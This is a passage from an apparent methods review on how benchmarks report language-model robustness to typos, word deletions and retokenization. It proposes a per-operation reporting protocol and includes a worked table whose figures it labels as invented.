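Romanou and colleagues group typos with split words, merged words, extra spaces and deleted function words as "word-level" noise. For each model, they report the largest drop caused by any type of noise in the group. This drop averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning across six multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest drop may come from typos for one model and from missing words for another, so the figures don't compare models under the same noise. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of kinds of noise in the group.

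Their brittleness score has a similar problem. It is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that occurs between versions of the same question:

brittleness = V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt)

V_item is the variation between questions. V_prompt is the average of q(1 − q) over all questions, where q is the fraction of a question's versions that the model answers correctly. If the model answers nine of ten versions correctly, q(1 − q) is 0.09. If the benchmark replaced three harmless versions with three harmful ones, the model might answer only six correctly, and the value would rise to 0.24. The finding that changes in wording and format account for up to half of a model's variance therefore depends on which changes the benchmark includes.

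Some studies combine the levels even earlier. In one condition, *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) swaps letters within words and then deletes words from the same text, so its results can't separate the effects of the two edits. It tests synonyms and paraphrases in their own conditions. Altıntaş and colleagues group lookalike letters, scanning errors, typos and spacing errors in a "Noise" column in their main results, though they also give a breakdown.

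A mean can understate the damage from noise as well as mix its causes. In *Going Deeper With Memories*, Khadangi (2026) tested byte-level models on text with deleted letters, repeated letters, spaced-out letters, capitals and random case. Khadangi reports each result separately, but also reports a mean that includes the clean score. If a model lost 12 points under each of the five edits, this mean would be only 10 points below its clean score.

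The least informative label is "noise" alone. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a test condition without giving the unit or rate of the noise in the main text. The paper's examples involve spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". Under this noise, Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 43 percent to 0. Guessing among the five options would give about 20 percent, so the model probably stopped answering in the expected format. A formatting failure should not count in a robustness score as a failure to understand noisy text.

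### Benchmarks that separate the levels

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 user requests with typos, lower-case text, missing punctuation or swapped neighbouring words, and reported each change separately. Among the 28 models with a clean accuracy above 30 percent, typos did the most harm, and their effect varied most between models. Word swaps lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and lower case did no measurable harm. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. Averaging all four changes would have made that difference look much smaller. The study used one random seed, and 2.2 points is 11 answers out of 500, so the small effects are uncertain for any single model.

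Separate curves can still be hard to compare. *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that reads text as images and plotted how much its performance fell under character noise, lookalike letters and word noise in separate panels. The character edits follow the method of Chai and colleagues, whereas the word edits affect 20, 40 or 60 percent of words and mix synonyms, reordering and deletion. Readers can therefore use the panels to compare reading text as images with reading it as tokens under each kind of noise, but not to judge whether character noise does more harm than word noise.

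*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the two levels more closely, defining deletion, swapping, repetition and insertion for both characters and words. But its character deletion is random, while its word deletion mainly removes filler words such as "also" and "actually", so the two deletions differ in how much meaning they remove as well as in their unit.

The stated rate can also count different things:

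| Study | Typo rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 0 to 50% | characters |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10, 40 and 70% | typos per word of text |
| Jain and colleagues | varied | tokens that contain a letter |
| Romanou and colleagues | 50% and 50% | words, and characters |

The second row refers to MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors in 12 languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025). In a text of 100 five-letter words, a rate of 10 percent produces about 41 misspelled words if it is measured per character, but at most 10 if it is measured in typos per word.

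Few papers report token statistics on noisy text. Altıntaş and colleagues calculated tokens per word and similar figures on clean parallel translations, and Xing and colleagues did so for their translation tests. *Phonemes to the Rescue* (2026) recalculates such statistics after deleting 5, 10 and 15 percent of the characters, but it compares tokenizers, not model scores under that noise. Tao and colleagues are unusual in measuring both the change in tokens and the change in model output.

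### Do the two levels make sense?

One objection to separate reporting is that the levels overlap, because a typo changes tokens too. Studies also label typos differently. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalog of 68 ways to alter a text, puts typos under "word_level", as Romanou and colleagues do, and reserves "character" for changes such as capitals, accents and lookalike letters. Other studies call typos character-level noise.

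Results should be reported with the edit operation and its measured effect on the tokens, whether the noise is labeled character-level or token-level. An edit that barely changes the tokens can still change the answer. In one of Tran's examples, replacing "of" with "off" made a model choose the wrong answer, although the question had 20 tokens before and after. A table entry such as "one real word replaced by another, no change in token count" describes this edit better than either label would.

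Two levels may also be too few. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models and found that changing the vocabulary of MMLU questions lowered scores by 7.7 points on average, while changing the sentence structure lowered them by 1.6. Both changes work with whole words, so a single "word-level" result would average two very different effects. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a model graded students' answers after a program had altered them, and synonyms lowered its reliability more than typos or scanning errors did. Some synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the model may have been right to mark those answers down.

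Given these results, the table should have a separate row for each operation. It should at least separate character edits from word and token edits, because the tokenizer is known to treat them differently.

The opposite objection is that the kind of noise hardly matters. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that choices such as using tabs instead of spaces had only a minor effect on performance, and it suggests that different perturbations are largely equivalent. That may be true of many formatting changes, but typos and word swaps had clearly different effects in the 41-model comparison, and Tao and colleagues' models agreed about missing words but not about misspelled ones. Testers also need separate results to find out whether two kinds of noise are equivalent.

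### A reporting protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis, not an established standard. Each step responds to a problem that one or more studies encountered.

1. Name the reader and its tokenizer, with their versions, and state whether the reader receives text or token IDs. Tokenizers split the same misspelling differently, and a list of edited tokens can change again when a program writes it out as text.

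2. State each operation, its unit, its rate and the parts of the text it may alter. Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with a simpler program that made the same four types of error but ignored the keyboard layout. At a typo rate of 40 percent, Gemma 3 4B scored 42.7 on arithmetic problems with MulTypo and 26.0 with the simpler program. At 70 percent the scores were 38.8 and 12.0. "Typos, 40 percent" is therefore not a sufficient description. The replacement rule matters for word edits too. Chan and colleagues drew replacement words from the vocabulary's alphabetic tokens, so models with different vocabularies could receive different words.

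3. Process the clean text with the same software at a noise rate of zero. Otherwise, tidied spaces and line breaks count as part of the damage.

4. Save the edited texts and record the share of words touched, the share re-segmented and the token-edit distance. A word counts as touched if an edit changed or removed it, and as re-segmented if it remains in the text with different token boundaries. These figures are necessary because equal noise rates can damage very different numbers of words. A sample should also go to human judges or a model to check that the text still contains what the task requires. In such a check by Romanou and colleagues, a judge model found that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost crucial information.

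5. Test several rates and plot one curve for each operation. A single rate can mislead, as the reversal in GPT-2's losses per token showed. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos but changed irregularly as they added spaces or line breaks. The score should be one that extra tokens don't distort.

6. Include retokenized text with no edits. One model lost more than a quarter of its score this way, so a drop under typos doesn't have to come from the spelling. Jain and colleagues give a convenient design, in which the typo rate and the retokenization rate both determine how many tokens the program alters. Equal rates do not guarantee equal splitting, so the tester still has to match the number of extra tokens.

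7. Compare the operations at equal shares of words touched, and again at equal token-edit distance. The first comparison removes the difference in the number of damaged words. The second shows whether the amount of token change explains the rest, which it did not in the tests by Tao and colleagues.

8. Repeat the test with a second tokenizer. The best choice is a pair of models that differ only in their tokenizers, such as two of the 14 that Altıntaş and colleagues released. If the second reader also has different training, the result shows whether the finding holds for another reader, but not whether the tokenizer caused the difference.

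9. Give the random seeds, confidence intervals and number of changed answers. When Tao and colleagues averaged over more than 1,000 inputs, a new seed changed the result by less than 0.3 percent, but with only 50 sentence pairs the sampling error was about 7 percent. They used ten seeds per noise level to compare models before and after training, where small differences mattered. Several noisy copies of one text are not independent, so intervals should come from resampling whole texts.

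The number of changed answers matters because gains and losses can cancel out in the accuracy score. Tran reports that replacing words with commonly confused ones lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points on 1,172 science questions, or about ten answers. Yet around 50 answers changed in each model. If all of them switched between right and wrong, about 30 became wrong and 20 became right.

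Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) uses this score for questions with four options:

robustness = 100 · (noisy accuracy − 0.25) / (clean accuracy − 0.25)

The formula becomes unstable when clean accuracy is close to 25 percent, so such models are best left out.

Matching the share of words touched takes a short calculation. To touch a share w of words with L letters each, the character noise rate has to be

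ε = 1 − (1 − w)^(1/L)

To alter 20 percent of five-letter words, the per-character noise rate should be about 4.4 percent. Real texts mix word lengths, so the tester should use the formula to choose a starting rate and then count the altered words.

There are alternatives to token-edit distance. *SuTRA* (2026), which presents a tokenizer for Indian languages, compares the tokens of 10,000 words per language before and after small changes. One of its measures is the Jaccard overlap, the number of different tokens that both versions share divided by the number that appear in either:

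J = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

Changing "doctor" to "doctorr" in the five-merge example gives the sets {doctor} and {doctor, r}, so J is 0.5. Changing it to "doctro" gives a J of 0. This measure is easy to interpret for single words, but it ignores order. Shuffled tokens passed straight to a model would still score 1, so token-edit distance is better for whole texts.

### The two readouts reported by level

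This table applies the protocol to readouts A and B. All the figures are invented. In cells with two values, the first is for A and the second for B. Each score comes from 1,000 explanations and five seeds, and has a 95 percent interval of ± 0.02.

| Condition | Words touched | Words re-segmented | Token-edit distance | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
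| Retokenized, no edits | 0% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Typos, 5% of characters | 19% / 34% | 18% / 33% | 0.38 / 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Typos, matched to 20% of words | 20% | 19% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Deletion, 20% of words | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Deletion, 40% of words | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

When both readouts have the same share of misspelled words, A's lead under typos shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02, which is within the uncertainty. B looked fragile mainly because the same rate of character errors damaged more of its long words. That is still a disadvantage if users make errors at a constant rate per keystroke, but it doesn't show that the reader handles each misspelled word worse in B.

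Readouts A and B respond differently to missing words. When 20 percent of the words are affected, deletion lowers A's score by 0.20 and B's by 0.10, while typos lower them by 0.11 and 0.13. At an equal token-edit distance of 0.40, deletion lowers both scores more than typos do. Retokenization lowers them by only 0.01 and 0.03, so most of the damage from typos comes from the misspellings or from their combination with broken tokens.

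A second table with the same rows would give the results for another tokenizer. If B's score under matched typos fell to 0.45 in that table, the tester would have to limit the conclusion to the first reader.

### When users need one number

Some users of a benchmark will object that real messages contain a mixture of errors and that they need one number to choose a system. A tester can calculate it from the separate results:

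overall score = w₁ · score₁ + w₂ · score₂ + …

The weights w are the shares of texts with each kind of noise, and they add up to 1. If 80 percent of a company's damaged messages have typos and the rest have missing words, the company would get 0.58 for A and 0.48 for B at the original rates. Another company can use its own shares without repeating the test. Neither company could make this adjustment from a pooled score alone.

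The formula assumes that each text has one kind of damage. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions for Qwen3-8B and found that combinations usually did more harm than single changes, with drops of up to about 45 percent. The order of the changes also mattered. In Tran's example, capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then joining the words produces "HelloWorld", while joining them first produces "Helloworld". If users often make typos and omit words in the same message, the tester should run that combination as a separate condition, with a stated order and its own weight.

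### Closed models

Companies that offer a model only through an interface may hide its tokenizer, its probabilities or both. A tester can still report the noise operations, their rates, the share of words changed and the accuracy of written answers. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on written answers, asking each model for the letter of the correct option.

If the provider reports how many input tokens it charges for, the tester can also compare the counts for clean and noisy text. The number of token edits is at least the difference between the counts, so a clean text with 100 tokens and a noisy version with 130 are at least 30 edits apart. If the counts are equal, every token could still have changed. A public tokenizer can be used to estimate the share re-segmented and the token-edit distance, but the report has to name the tokenizer and say that it is a stand-in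 for the model's own.

Testers can't retokenize a closed model's input if its interface accepts only text, and they can't compute measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence if it doesn't return probabilities. Running an open model on the same texts can show how much new token boundaries harm that model, but not how much they harm the closed model.

Closed models may also give different answers to the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and acknowledge that they can't separate this randomness from the effect of the altered text. Repeating the clean questions several times would show how many answers change when the text stays the same. If 3 percent of answers change between clean runs and 5 percent change after typos, most of the apparent sensitivity to typos could be ordinary variation between runs.
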